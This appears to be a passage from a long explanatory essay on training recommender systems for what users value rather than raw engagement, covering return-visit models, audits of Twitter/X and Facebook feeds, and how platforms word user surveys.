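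For someone training a recommender, the experiment's main limitation is that it measured time on apps. It shows that much of the viewing was unwanted, but not which videos or posts people would have skipped. Some of the time was also spent in web browsers, where a recommender may have played no part.

### Inferring value from the timing of return visits

Ordinary training may make a recommender more likely to confuse impulse with value. Lerman argues that impulsive reactions are more frequent than considered judgments and vary less from person to person. They are therefore easier to predict, and a system trained to predict behaviour comes to rely on them.

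In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues (2024) propose inferring value from when people come back instead of how long they stay. They reason that a gripping but worthless session may tempt someone to return soon afterwards, but its effect fades quickly, while a valuable session keeps bringing them back over a longer period.

They express this with a Hawkes process, a statistical model in which each event makes further events more likely for a while. Here the events are visits:

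visit rate now = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁s) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over all the user's past visits, and s is the time since each one. The baseline μ is the rate at which the user would visit anyway. For each past visit, α₁ is the expected number of further visits that impulse triggers, and α₂ is the expected number that value triggers. The βs determine how quickly these effects fade. Agarwal and colleagues assume that β₁ is larger than β₂, so the effect of impulse fades faster.

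Their simulations use β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose these are rates per day, and compare two sessions. An evening of gossip videos has α₁ = 0.4 and α₂ = 0.1, and an evening of documentaries has α₁ = 0.1 and α₂ = 0.4. Immediately afterwards, the gossip raises the visit rate by 1.7 visits a day and the documentaries raise it by 0.8. A day later, the gossip adds 0.07 and the documentaries 0.15. Each evening triggers half an extra visit in total, so a platform that only counted return visits would rate them equally, even though the visits triggered by the documentaries tend to come later.

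To connect visits with content, the method describes each item by a list of numbers representing its features. Each user has two lists of weights, one for impulse and one for value. α₁ increases with how well a session's items match the impulse weights, and α₂ with how well they match the value weights. A program then searches for the weights and fading rates that make the user's pattern of visits most probable. The system ranks items by the value weights alone.

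Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough data, this procedure finds the right weights if their model is correct and certain conditions hold. The two effects must fade at different rates, and the user's sessions must be varied enough to cover every kind of feature. A session's content must also not depend on the timing of the user's earlier visits. Real feeds can easily break this last condition, for instance by showing users the posts they missed during a week away.

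The researchers tested the method only on simulated users whose visits followed the model. Ranking by the estimated value weights gave these users much higher welfare than ranking for engagement did. This is evidence that the estimation works when people behave as the model assumes, but not that real people behave that way.

*Learning to Suggest Breaks* (2022) also links how often people visit to what they get out of their visits. In its model, users visit more often when the content is worth more than a threshold and less often when it isn't. Long stretches of viewing also use up their interest, so a well-timed break can help. But the breaks are meant to increase long-run engagement, so the goal is still to get users to return.

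### Estimating value from one trusted button

In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2020) treat value as a hidden yes-or-no fact about each recommendation and estimate how strongly each user action indicates it. Their method needs an anchor, which is one action whose meaning they are prepared to trust. They chose Twitter's "See less often" button because they assumed that nobody presses it on something they value.

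They rejected the favourite button, the more obvious choice, because people also use it to bookmark a tweet or end a conversation.

Very few people press "See less often", but the presses can still help estimate how often other actions, such as clicks, involve unwanted material. Suppose people press it on 5% of the notifications they don't value and never on the ones they do. If they pressed it on 25 of 1,000 notifications they had clicked, then about 500 of the 1,000 were unwanted, so a click indicates value about half the time.

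That calculation ignores that people often click a notification to find out what it is before rejecting it. Suppose this makes them press the button on 10% of the unwanted notifications they click. The same 25 presses now imply only 250 unwanted notifications, so a click indicates value 75% of the time.

Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data on Twitter notifications, covering millions of users, and started from a 50% chance that any notification was valued. When they left out the connection between opening a notification and pressing the button, opening a notification lowered the estimated chance to 32%. When they included it, opening a notification raised the chance to 65%. Watching a video raised it to 77%, clicking on a link to 84%, and replying to 93%.

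The model could also account for combinations of actions. Spending a long time in the app indicated value 91% of the time if the user had opened the app from the notification, but only 64% of the time if they were already in the app when they clicked the notification. The usual weighted sum of separate actions cannot represent this difference.

These percentages depend partly on assumptions the researchers chose. They assumed that nobody valued a set of notifications Twitter had sent at random, and used that set to learn how people treat unwanted notifications. They also assumed that people valued half of the notifications Twitter's algorithm had selected. Milli and colleagues warn that if the algorithm had learned to attract clicks, people would have clicked more on its selections for reasons unrelated to value, and the method would have counted some of those clicks as approval.

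The choice of "See less often" as the anchor is also a problem. It identifies what people reject, but someone in the middle of a guilty pleasure or a furious argument may not press it. The model estimated an 80% chance that a person valued a tweet if they had lingered on it for more than 6 seconds, and a 95% chance for more than 12. Some of those people may have been unable to look away rather than reading with interest.

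Milli and colleagues checked that their measure's results made sense, for example, that a retweet counted for more than a click on a link. They didn't judge the measure by whether it raises engagement, because they designed it to capture something other than engagement. They also recommend testing whether it predicts what users say they value and whether people complain or quit once a platform ranks by it, but didn't report such tests.

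### Views that people merely tolerate

People sometimes open a video because it looks promising, give it a chance, and realize it isn't what they wanted, without ever being hooked. Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) call this tolerance in *Hesitation and Tolerance in Recommender Systems*.

Researchers ran two surveys of users of a Chinese website for software developers about clicks and viewing that don't reflect real interest. In the first, with 5,556 valid responses, 88% agreed that skimming a video, or watching much less of it than usual, meant that a person wasn't really interested. For online shopping, 90% said the same about clicking on a product without then buying it or adding it to the cart. In the second, with 2,879 valid responses, 59% said they felt frustrated, felt annoyed or felt their time had been wasted when they spent a long time on a recommendation before finding that they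 weren't interested. The yes-or-no questions described these situations in some detail, which may have encouraged people to agree.

The researchers compare each person's behaviour with their own habits. Stopping a video at 30% may be a sign of tolerance in someone who usually watches 80%, but it means little in someone who usually stops at 30%. In data from the shopping site Taobao and the video app Kuaishou, people who showed more signs of tolerance were less active. This doesn't show that bad recommendations made them less active, since people already losing interest in an app would also watch less of each video.

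Stronger evidence comes from an A/B test on a video platform with millions of users. Zou and colleagues changed the training labels so that the system no longer treated a tolerated view as a sign of full interest. In the best of several results, the share of people who came back the next day rose by 0.67%. If this is a relative increase, a platform with a next-day return rate of 60% would go to about 60.4%, which is a useful gain for a change that takes so little work.

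The method finds videos that disappoint people, such as clickbait. It would do little about the cliffhangers in the earlier example, because a person who can't stop watching finishes the video, and finishing is recorded as full interest.

### Why people come back

Zou and colleagues judged their change by whether people returned, and Agarwal and colleagues infer value from the same behaviour. Both approaches work only if people return because they think it is worthwhile overall. Kleinberg and colleagues assume this in their model, where System 2 alone decides whether to open the app.

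Even there, a return visit is weak evidence of how much the user values a session. In the table above, the user keeps coming back whether a session is worth 4 or 1. A person with nothing better to do (a low W) will put up with an even worse feed.

In practice, people also return from habit. When Allcott and colleagues paid people to use their phones less, their use stayed lower for at least six weeks after the payments ended. The experiment measured minutes of use, not visits, but if visits follow the same pattern, some of them result from earlier use and would happen even if the feed had got worse. Agarwal and colleagues' method treats whatever fades slowly as value, so it could count such a habit as approval. They acknowledge that their model leaves out long-term addictive behaviour.

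How much habit distorts the ranking depends on what creates the habit. If every session strengthens it equally, all items get the same undeserved credit and their order doesn't change. But if some content is especially good at creating habits, such as a serial with a new episode every evening, the system would learn to favour it whether or not people were glad to have the habit. Many people are glad of their habits, and someone who opens a language lesson every morning without thinking about it may fully endorse doing so.

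People may not take habit into account even when they decide deliberately. Participants in the *Digital Addiction* experiment correctly predicted that cutting their phone use during the paid weeks would reduce it afterwards. If they had acted on this, those who knew that payments were coming would have started cutting down early to make the later reduction easier. Their early reduction was only 12% of what the study's model predicted for people who took full account of the habit.

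Zou and colleagues recognize that people may return out of habit, compulsion or a lack of alternatives, but their A/B test can't separate those reasons from satisfaction. A platform could help separate them by testing a new ranking as usual and also offering a random half of each group the option to set time limits for the next day. If the new ranking adds ten minutes a day among people not offered limits but only three among people who can set them, then people would rather not spend most of the extra time when they have an easy way to refuse it in advance.

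## Checking a live feed against what its users say they want

Only a platform can run an A/B test on its own ranking. But outside researchers can copy the posts from a person's real feed, ask that person which ones they want to see, and compare the answers with those for a feed that isn't ranked by predicted engagement.

### How an outside audit works

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (*PNAS Nexus*, 2025) reports an audit of this kind. In February 2023, 806 American Twitter users installed a browser extension that copied the first ten tweets in their algorithmic feed, with an overlay hiding the tweets while it worked. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from the accounts each person followed. On average, 2.35 tweets appeared in both sets.

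The researchers then shuffled the two sets together and asked about each tweet. Participants judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy the author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If the tweet was political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it was hostile to the other side, and how it changed their feelings about people on the left and right. Finally, they answered "yes", "no" or "indifferent" when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like this one when they used Twitter.

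The researchers used the chronological set to separate the algorithm's choices from the user's own, since someone who follows a lot of angry accounts will see angry tweets in either feed. But the comparison alone can't show whether the algorithm's choices match what the user wants. The algorithm might pick the angriest tweets from those accounts, and the user might prefer them, so the researchers also had to ask users about each tweet.

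To turn the answers into an effect, they averaged each person's answers for each feed and took the difference:

effect = average over people of (engagement feed − chronological feed) / SD

SD is the standard deviation, which here measures how much the average for the chronological feed varies from person to person. Suppose "yes" counts as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1, and someone rates ten tweets from each feed. If they say yes to five tweets in the engagement feed and no to two, that feed's average is 0.3. If they say yes to four and no to two in the chronological feed, its average is 0.2, so the difference is 0.1. If the average difference across all participants is also 0.1, and the standard deviation is 0.5, the effect is 0.2 SD.

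### What Twitter's algorithm added

The audit's main results were:

| Measure | Engagement feed compared with chronological (SD) |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 |
| Happiness felt by readers | +0.12 |
| Partisanship of tweets | +0.24 |
| Hostility towards the other political side (out-group animosity) | +0.24 |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 |
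| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, political only | −0.18 |

If the averages follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 SD means the typical engagement feed was angrier than about 68% of the chronological feeds. An effect of 0.06 SD means people wanted its tweets more than those in about 52% of the chronological feeds, where 50% would be no difference. Yet Twitter's own experiments had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform. If time spent were a good guide to what people say they want, they should have shown a much stronger preference for the engagement feed's tweets.

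The algorithm did worst on political tweets. The ones it selected expressed much more anger than the chronological ones (0.75 SD), and people wanted them less. Since the score across all topics rose slightly, the algorithm presumably did better on everything else. A platform that tracked only average satisfaction would have missed this problem, so it needs to break its survey results down by topic.

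The algorithm made readers feel more of all four emotions. The researchers had expected it to make them happier and less angry, reasoning that platforms test their feeds for retention and that people return to things that make them feel good. Readers' judgments of the tweets could reflect their own politics, so the researchers also had GPT-4 label the tweets' emotions and politics from the text. Its labels showed broadly the same pattern.

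### A feed ranked by the answers

The researchers also used the survey answers to simulate a different feed. They took the roughly twenty tweets each person had rated and kept the ten they rated highest, breaking ties at random. This feed had less anger, sadness and anxiety than Twitter's engagement feed, and more happiness. It was also less partisan and less hostile.

But most of the drop in partisanship came from removing tweets by the reader's political opponents. The feed also contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side and about as many attacks on the other side as before.

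An invented example shows how this can look like an improvement. A left-leaning user's feed has six political tweets out of ten. Four are from the left, and two of those attack the right. The other two are from the right, and both attack the left. The user says no to the two tweets from the right, and two cat pictures replace them. The number of political tweets falls from six to four, and the number of hostile ones falls from four to two. But the left's share of the political tweets rises from 67% to 100%, and both remaining attacks are on the right.

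Compared with the engagement feed, the simulated feed was more pleasant but didn't significantly change how readers felt about their own side or their opponents.

Many tweets tie because users can give only three possible answers. If a person says yes to seven tweets and is indifferent to six, the feed needs three of those six to fill its ten places. The researchers tried filling such places with tweets that weren't hostile to the other side, instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content and avoided the increase in tweets from the reader's own side.

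The rule never puts a tweet the person rejected above one they wanted. It uses the designer's goal of reducing hostility only to order tweets the person rated equally, so how much it can achieve depends on how many ties there are. If people could rate tweets from 1 to 100, there would be few ties.

The Twitter audit has important limits. Its simulated feed drew on about twenty tweets, about half of them selected by Twitter's engagement algorithm, whereas a real feed draws on hundreds of candidates. People might have welcomed civil tweets from the other side if the pool had contained more of them. The simulation also used each person's actual answers, while a platform would have to predict most of them.

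The participants were younger and more Democratic than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey: 53% were aged 18–34, compared with 33%, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. The main political effects still held for left-leaning and right-leaning participants separately, although left-leaning participants' feelings about their own side didn't improve significantly.

The audit also captured each feed at a single moment. Gauthier and colleagues found on X that an algorithm can change whom people follow, so the chronological feeds may already have reflected some of its influence, and the comparison would then understate its total effect. People may also have tired while answering questions about twenty tweets in a row, and the wording of a survey question can shift the answers.

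### Values, likes and replies on X

Researchers can ask people what matters to them in life, rather than asking about individual posts, and check whether their feed promotes posts that express the same values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, did this with 715 American users of X in September and October 2024. They used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic human values, which includes caring, tradition and societal security. Participants stated their own values, and the researchers trained a language model on human judgments to label the values expressed in posts.

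A browser extension collected posts from the accounts each participant followed on X, along with their algorithmic "For You" feed. The researchers then estimated how much each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would be promoted into the "For You" feed. The comparison therefore leaves out the posts X added from accounts the participant didn't follow.

They compared rankings using Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. For n values, it is:

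ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a value's places in the two rankings. Take an invented user and just five of the values:

| Value | User's ranking | Frequency in followed accounts | Promotion by X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caring | 1 | 2 | 5 |
| Preserving nature | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Dependability | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Societal security | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Tradition | 5 | 4 | 2 |

The first two columns are invented, but the last shows the order in which the study found that X promotes these five values. The user's ranking has a correlation of 0.8 with the posts from followed accounts and −0.8 with what X promotes. This user is an extreme case, and the average correlations across the real participants and all 19 values were 0.302 and −0.150. People followed accounts that tended to share their values, and the algorithm then tended to favour posts that expressed other values.

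The second correlation was weak and differed by party. It was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans, though both groups followed accounts that matched their values equally well. In a replication, it was −0.199 for Democrats and +0.037 for Republicans. So the evidence of a mismatch is much stronger for Democrats. Both groups believed the algorithm was closer to their values than it was.

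Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what people did over the next 24 hours. They calculated the same correlation for the values in posts that participants liked, reposted or replied to:

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Repost | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Like | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Reply | −0.070 | 0.056 |

People mostly liked and reposted things that matched their values, but their replies were almost unrelated to their values. Stanford University (2026) summarized the study as finding that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The table doesn't support such a broad claim, which is wrong for likes and reposts.

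Replies matter because X weights them heavily. They made up only 6.8% of the engagement the researchers recorded, but in code that Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply could count 27 times as much as a predicted like. If every other action had the same weight as a like, replies would supply about 66% of the score from these actions. With the weights X published in August 2026, where a reply counts ten times as much as a like, replies would supply 42%.

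The researchers suggest that this could create a feedback loop. A Democrat sees a post that offends their values and replies to object. The algorithm learns that they reply to such posts and shows them more, which gives them more to object to. Republicans may be less prone to this because the most popular posts on X are closer to their values and give them less to object to.

This explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is limited. The analysis of participants' own engagement covered 961 actions by 149 people. If 6.8% of those actions were replies, the figures for replies rest on about 65 actions. The study also observed what people did without changing what they saw, and Epstein and colleagues call for larger studies that test the cause directly.

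A mismatch in values doesn't prove that people don't want a post, either. Someone who cares about nature may want to know what their opponents are saying about drilling for oil, and may enjoy arguing with them. As with comments on Facebook, a platform could check by asking people whether they want more posts like the ones they replied to, and comparing their answers with those for posts they liked. If people often say no about posts they replied to, the platform could give replies less weight, even though they take more effort than likes, or train separate predictors for friendly and hostile replies.

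### Choosing a feed for someone else

People might tell a researcher they want better content than they really do, to look good. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia tried to avoid this by asking young adults to design a news feed for somebody else.

Participants aged 18–24 had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight real Facebook posts, reacting as they normally would. They then saw eight other posts from the same kinds of sources and divided ten coins among them to show how much of each kind they would like in an ideal feed. The researchers counted a gap if someone had engaged with a low-quality kind of source, such as a conspiracy page, and then given it at most one coin.

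Of the 38 people who reached this stage, 34 showed a gap. The threshold was low, because anyone dividing ten whole coins among eight posts has to give at least three of them one coin or none. The four without a gap couldn't go on to the interviews, so the rest of the study covers only people whose stated and revealed preferences already differed.

Twenty people completed usable interviews. Each chose one of three imagined users (a liberal activist, an undecided free thinker or a young conservative) and explained what that person's feed should be like. They then chose and ranked posts from a set of fifteen and compared their feed with one that ranked the same posts by total engagement.

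The participants' feeds resembled the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered ones did. The participants' feeds had more trustworthy sources near the top, and most participants found them more satisfying. Participants often talked about accuracy and showing both sides. One put Fox News and CNN next to each other so that the reader wouldn't get a constant stream of one kind of content. Only five of the twenty mentioned entertainment as a value.

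Four participants produced something closer to the engagement feed. Two deliberately thought like a social media company and tried to hold people's attention. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know American politics or the news outlets well enough to tell which sources were reliable. The last two participants' answers would be a poor training signal even if they were sincere, because people can want accurate news without being able to recognize it.

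Asking people to design a feed for an imagined person may reduce the pressure to look good, but people may want different things for others than for themselves. Parents often serve their children more vegetables than they eat themselves, and someone may think a young conservative ought to read both sides without wanting to do so on their own phone after work. The exercise asked people what a good feed would contain, which brings it closer to reflective preference than a quick rating, but they were judging another person's feed.

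### Would stated preferences bring more of one's own group?

The simulated Twitter feed increased the share of political content from the reader's own side. *Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) found evidence on Facebook that ranking by stated preference would reduce the share of content from people of the reader's own race or religion.

In one study, 662 American Facebook users shared their screens during video calls. Research assistants recorded the first 60 posts in each person's News Feed and the apparent race of anyone who had posted. Participants rated each post from a person on a scale from 1 ("can skip") to 7 (definitely wanting to see it). Among posts with the same rating, Facebook placed those by people of the participant's own race 1.19 places higher on average.

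For 104 participants, the researchers also recorded the last ten posts they had reacted to or commented on. The share of posts by people of their own race was:

| Set of posts | Own-race share |
|---|---|
| The ten they most wanted to see | 44.7% |
| The first ten Facebook showed them | 50.5% |
| The last ten they interacted with | 59.9% |

A feed that followed these people's ratings would therefore show them more posts from friends of other races than Facebook's did. A study of 200 users in India found a similar bias between Hindus and Muslims. Their feeds ranked posts from a user's own religious group 1.11 places higher than equally wanted posts from the other group.

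Agan and colleagues attribute the bias to how quickly people scroll and react. When people decide automatically, they favour members of their own group more than they would after thinking, and an algorithm trained on those decisions learns to do the same. As further evidence, the researchers found no detectable racial bias in Facebook's friend suggestions, where people say they choose more carefully. That comparison is less direct, because participants rated how familiar they were with each suggested friend, not how much they wanted to add them.

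The researchers also tested the idea by having 981 people choose films recommended by strangers. Each recommendation carried a randomly assigned name that suggested the recommender's race and gender. People with plenty of time were 1.4 percentage points more likely to choose a film if the recommender belonged to their own group, and people who were rushed were 3.1 points more likely. An algorithm trained on the rushed choices ranked own-group recommendations 2.7 places higher than others, compared with about one place for an algorithm trained on the unhurried choices. In a second experiment with 753 white men, neither the rushed nor the unhurried participants significantly favoured their own group, but the algorithm trained on rushed choices was again the more biased.

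One possible reason that stated preferences would increase in-group content on Twitter but reduce it on Facebook is that people favour their own political side deliberately as well as automatically, as the researchers who audited Twitter suggest. Someone who would be ashamed to ignore a friend because of race may be happy to ignore a political opponent. Another difference is that a friend's race is little guide to whether their holiday photos are worth seeing, whereas a tweet's political side is part of its content.

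People may also be more willing to admit to political bias. If so, some of the difference would reflect what they tell researchers rather than what they want. Agan and colleagues tried to rule this out by not telling participants that the study was about race, and none of the 50 participants they asked to guess its purpose mentioned race. To hide a bias, participants would also have had to keep track of their ratings for each group across dozens of posts.

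Engagement may also bias the two algorithms in opposite directions. On Facebook, people interacted with friends of other races less than their ratings would suggest, so the algorithm underestimated how much they wanted those friends' posts. On Twitter, people may reply to opponents whose tweets they would rather not see, so the algorithm overestimates how much they want those tweets. Correcting these errors shows Facebook users more posts from the out-group and Twitter users fewer. If this is right, the speed of a reaction can't be the whole explanation, because an angry reply usually takes longer than a like.

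The posts also differed. Facebook users were mostly rating posts from people they had chosen as friends, while about half of the Twitter pool came from an algorithm that favoured angry and hostile tweets. People who said no to a tweet from the other political side may have been rejecting its tone rather than its politics. Kim and colleagues offer a little support for this. Their participants chose from a deliberately balanced set of posts and made feeds about as politically mixed as the engagement feed. But they were choosing for somebody else, and six of the twenty were independents.

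A new audit could separate the effect of tone from that of politics by adding civil posts from the other side to each person's pool and asking the same questions about them. If people reject these posts about as often as the hostile ones, they mainly want to avoid their opponents. If they accept most of them, a feed ranked by stated preference could be calmer and more politically mixed, as long as it has enough civil posts to choose from.

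## Writing the survey question

In the Twitter audit, people answered yes, no or indifferent when asked whether they wanted to see tweets like the one in front of them. In the Facebook study, people rated posts from 1 to 7. A platform that wants to train on such answers also has to choose a question, and training will then optimize its feed for whatever that question measures.

### One video, one evening or the whole service

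An item-level survey is the easiest kind to train on, because engineers can attach each answer to a particular item. It can also clear up some of the ambiguity in a like. Cunningham and colleagues point out that someone who likes a photo of a celebrity at the Grammys may care about the awards, the artist or her dress, and the platform can use a survey to find out which. But answers to "Do you want to see more posts like this?" are still ambiguous, because the platform has to guess what "like this" means. Item-level surveys also miss effects that build up across items, since a person may truthfully say that each of thirty videos was worth their time and still regret spending the evening watching them.

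One answer about a topic covers thousands of items, which is why many apps ask new users to tick their interests. But a topic leaves out most of what makes an item appealing. According to Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026), a good match also depends on things like audio, production style, mood and motivation. Someone who ticks "cooking" may want quiet recipe videos but be shown loud cooking contests.

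A survey about a whole session can reveal problems with the mix of content. YouTube has asked people whether that day's homepage had too many clickbait videos, or too few from new topics and channels. The second complaint isn't about any one video, so engineers have to work out what to change. Some platforms ask about the last session at the start of the next one, so anyone annoyed enough to leave for good never sees the question.

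Questions about the whole service come closest to what a company would like to claim, such as that its users are satisfied or better off. But they are the hardest to train on, because a person who sees 100 posts a day for six weeks and then answers one question has given a single answer about 4,200 posts.

### Enjoyment, interest, worth, return and the world

Platforms can ask about the same video in quite different ways:

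| Subject | Example | What it measures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyment | "Did you enjoy this video?" | Pleasure while watching | Regret about having watched |
| Interest | "To what extent does this video match your interests?" | Fit with tastes the person already recognizes | Whether the video was any good, and new interests |
| Worth | "Was this video worth your time?" | Value compared with the time spent | Better uses of that time, and errors the viewer didn't notice |
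| Return | How likely the viewer is to come back to the platform for "more posts like this" | Expected behaviour | Whether the person would be glad to return |
| Effect on the world | "Is this post good for the world?" | A judgment about everyone | What the person wants to see |

The questions about interest, worth and return come from *Retentive Relevance*, a 2026 paper by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues at Meta. They collected about 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each question from users of a video feed in 18 countries, then averaged each person's answers for each type of content and compared the averages. Answers about returning had a correlation of 0.63 with answers about worth and 0.58 with answers about interest. Squaring these correlations gives the shared variation, about 40% and 34%, so a platform can't treat the questions as interchangeable.

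The overlap also depended on the subject. For videos about learning, motivation and do-it-yourself, expecting to return overlapped more with worth (0.69) than with interest (0.55). For celebrities, technology and fashion, it overlapped more with interest (0.65) than with worth (0.51). Replacing "worth your time" with the question about returning would therefore probably change feeds more for people who watch celebrity videos than for people who watch do-it-yourself videos.

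None of these questions is a reliable test of accuracy. Cunningham (2023), in *Ranking by Engagement*, writes from experience at Facebook that answers to most such questions closely track engagement and often conflict with objective measures of quality. People often rate misinformation as "informative" and "worth my time". They may well be sincere, since someone who believes a false story thinks they have learned something from it.

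### Asking at once or later

Bakhshi and colleagues showed their questions immediately after a video, with a thumbnail that people could play again. The questions appeared at random, whether the person had watched the video or skipped it. This way people remember what they are rating, and the answers aren't limited to videos people chose to finish.

Some of a video's value only becomes clear later. A viewer surveyed right after a recipe video can't know whether the cake will rise, or how tired they will be tomorrow. A viewer in the middle of a binge is also answering with the next video ready to play.

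Asking the next day takes these consequences into account, but by then a person may have forgotten most of the forty videos they saw and remember only the best one, or the one that made them furious. A platform could ask some viewers immediately and a random group of others a day later. Immediate answers are a poor guide for videos that the second group rates much lower.

### When everyone answers 4 or 5

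Several participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up had trouble getting respondents to give answers other than 4 or 5 on five-point scales. Asking whether a video was "worth your time" sets a low bar, and in practice it doesn't separate videos that were somewhat worth watching from those that were very worth watching.

YouTube has used a lopsided scale to spread the answers out: "not good", "good", "very good", "extremely good" and "absolutely outstanding". Suppose ten people watch each of two videos. On an ordinary five-point scale from "very bad" to "very good", both videos get two ratings of "good" and eight of "very good", so both average 4.8. On YouTube's scale, the "good" ratings might stay the same, while the other eight for the first video become two "very good", two "extremely good" and four "absolutely outstanding". For the second video, they might become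 seven "very good" and one "extremely good". The averages are now 3.8 and 2.9, which gives YouTube a reason to rank the first video higher.

Only one of the five options is negative, so viewers have to answer "not good" for everything from dull to appalling videos. A scale like this helps a platform find its best videos but not its worst. Because the other four options are all positive, a claim that 90% of viewers rated a video "good" or better would mean little.

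A scale with more steps would produce fewer ties than the three possible answers in the Twitter audit did, but people may not use the extra steps consistently. Two people who feel the same way about an item might rate it 7 and 9 out of 10.

### "You" or "people"

Cunningham and colleagues report that platforms have often gotten significantly different answers when they ask "Does this post make you angry?" than when they ask whether it would anger people in general. Survey researchers have long used the indirect question to get around certain biases. For example, someone who doesn't like to admit that a stranger's post angers them can still say that it would anger other people.

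Yet a calm person can also sincerely say that a post would anger others, and they may be wrong. A feed that demotes posts based on the indirect question could hide a post that hardly anyone is angry about because its viewers misjudge one another. The direct question can miss anger that people won't admit to.

Questions about habits and tastes have a similar problem. People tend to overstate how much news they follow, according to research reviewed in *Media Measurement Matters* (Wittenberg, Baum and colleagues, 2023). A feed trained on answers like these would fit how its users like to see themselves. That might be closer to what they want on reflection, or it might just fill the feed with news they scroll past.

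Fatigue is another source of error. After enough surveys, people may start skipping them or tapping the same answer every time. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) used a browser extension to test alternative feeds on Facebook, Reddit and X for six months around the 2024 US election. Its first survey received 16,823 responses, the second 5,700 and the third 3,739, or 22% of the first. This drop doesn't prove fatigue, because many people had also stopped using the extension. A platform could test for fatigue by randomly varying how many surveys people get, then checking whether those who get more answer faster or give the same rating more often.

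### Why answers about the whole service rarely move

In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people to compare users who had the new "meaningful social interactions" feed ranking with a holdout group that had gone six months without it. Cunningham and colleagues report that the survey found no difference in general well-being. If the two groups were the same size, the survey had a good chance of detecting a difference of 0.02 standard deviations, so any real effect was probably very small.

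That result is typical. Even substantial ranking changes have usually shifted broad attitudes, such as polarization, by less than 0.05 SD. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.05 SD with a single survey, a team needs about 6,300 answers in each group. For 0.02 SD, it needs about 39,000. Questions about satisfaction with the service are only slightly more sensitive. In another test of the 2018 ranking, the number of people reporting the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. An internal Facebook document described such measures as "often too noisy to give guidance in everyday product decisions."

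Stray and colleagues found that their five alternative feeds, taken together, reduced an index of hostility between political parties by 0.027 SD. They surveyed people before and after the change, which removes some of the variation between individuals. They found no effect on well-being, though participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms.

These measures move so little partly because a person's well-being depends far more on their health, job and family than on the order of posts in a feed. Like the chronological-feed experiments, these tests miss any effect that works through people whose feeds haven't changed. An average can also hide a large effect on a few people, since, as Cunningham and colleagues note, an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for 10% of users. Diet videos, for example, may seriously harm someone with an eating disorder without affecting most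 viewers. So a null result in these experiments doesn't show that the platform has no effect on well-being.

Narrower questions work better than general ones about well-being or satisfaction. When Instagram hid the number of likes on posts, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, while general well-being didn't change. Meta has also regularly asked people whether they had experienced particular problems, such as bullying or nudity, in the past seven days. In a 2020 experiment, recent changes to Instagram made the bullying people reported less severe but no less common. A single question about satisfaction probably wouldn't detect that kind of difference.

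### Choosing a question for what it correlates with

Platforms often test several wordings and compare the answers with measures they already have. Cunningham, a former Facebook employee, says they commonly pick the wording whose answers best match their internal measures of quality and of sensitive content, such as hate speech. This is how platforms end up with awkward questions such as "Is this good for the world?" Former employees have said that Facebook chose that question because its answers tracked other measures of misinformation.

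Suppose a team wants a survey question on which users give false stories low ratings, and it tries three questions on the same posts. Ratings on "Was this informative?" have a correlation of +0.1 with falsehood, ratings on "Was this worth your time?" have a correlation of 0, and ratings on "Is this good for the world?" have a correlation of −0.3. The team picks the third question and demotes posts that score badly on it. The company can then truthfully say that it is following its users' judgment, but only on the question the team picked because it gave the result they wanted.

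Facebook had a motive for doing this, because a survey let it reduce misinformation without appearing to judge what was true. Cunningham recalls that in 2020 the company told News Feed engineers to avoid words like "trust", "quality" and "authority" and to refer only to user preferences. Cunningham and colleagues say that a platform can search for "an innocuous question that justifies a more controversial intervention."

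Checking a question against other evidence is also ordinary good practice, and a question whose answers correlated with nothing would be useless. But the choice of evidence affects what the question ends up measuring. Keeping the wording that best matches what people say after careful thought gives the team a better measure of their preferences, while keeping the wording that best matches fact-checkers' labels gives it a cheap way to detect misinformation. A misinformation detector may be very useful, but the company should describe it as one. Either way, the team should retest the winning question on new people, because the best of twenty wordings will owe part of its apparent advantage to luck.

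### Does "Will you come back?" report a preference?

Bakhshi and colleagues chose their question about returning in a similar way, starting from the behaviour they wanted to predict, retention, and working backwards to a wording. The answers were better predictors of whether people came back the next day than engagement signals or answers to the questions about interest and worth.

The answers are arguably stated preferences, because people give them when asked and usually plan to return to things they like. The correlation of 0.63 with "worth your time" supports this.

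But the question is about what people expect to do, which can differ from what they want. Someone trying to quit celebrity gossip might honestly answer "very likely" and wish it weren't true. Someone who has just learned to fix a dripping tap might say the video was completely worth their time but that they are unlikely to return for more like it. A person who opens the app every morning out of habit may answer "likely" whatever the video was. Before the main survey, the researchers interviewed eight people about the wording and found that they clearly distinguished "Was this good?" from "Will I come back for more like this?" This suggests that people understand the question, but it also confirms that they answer it by predicting what they will do.

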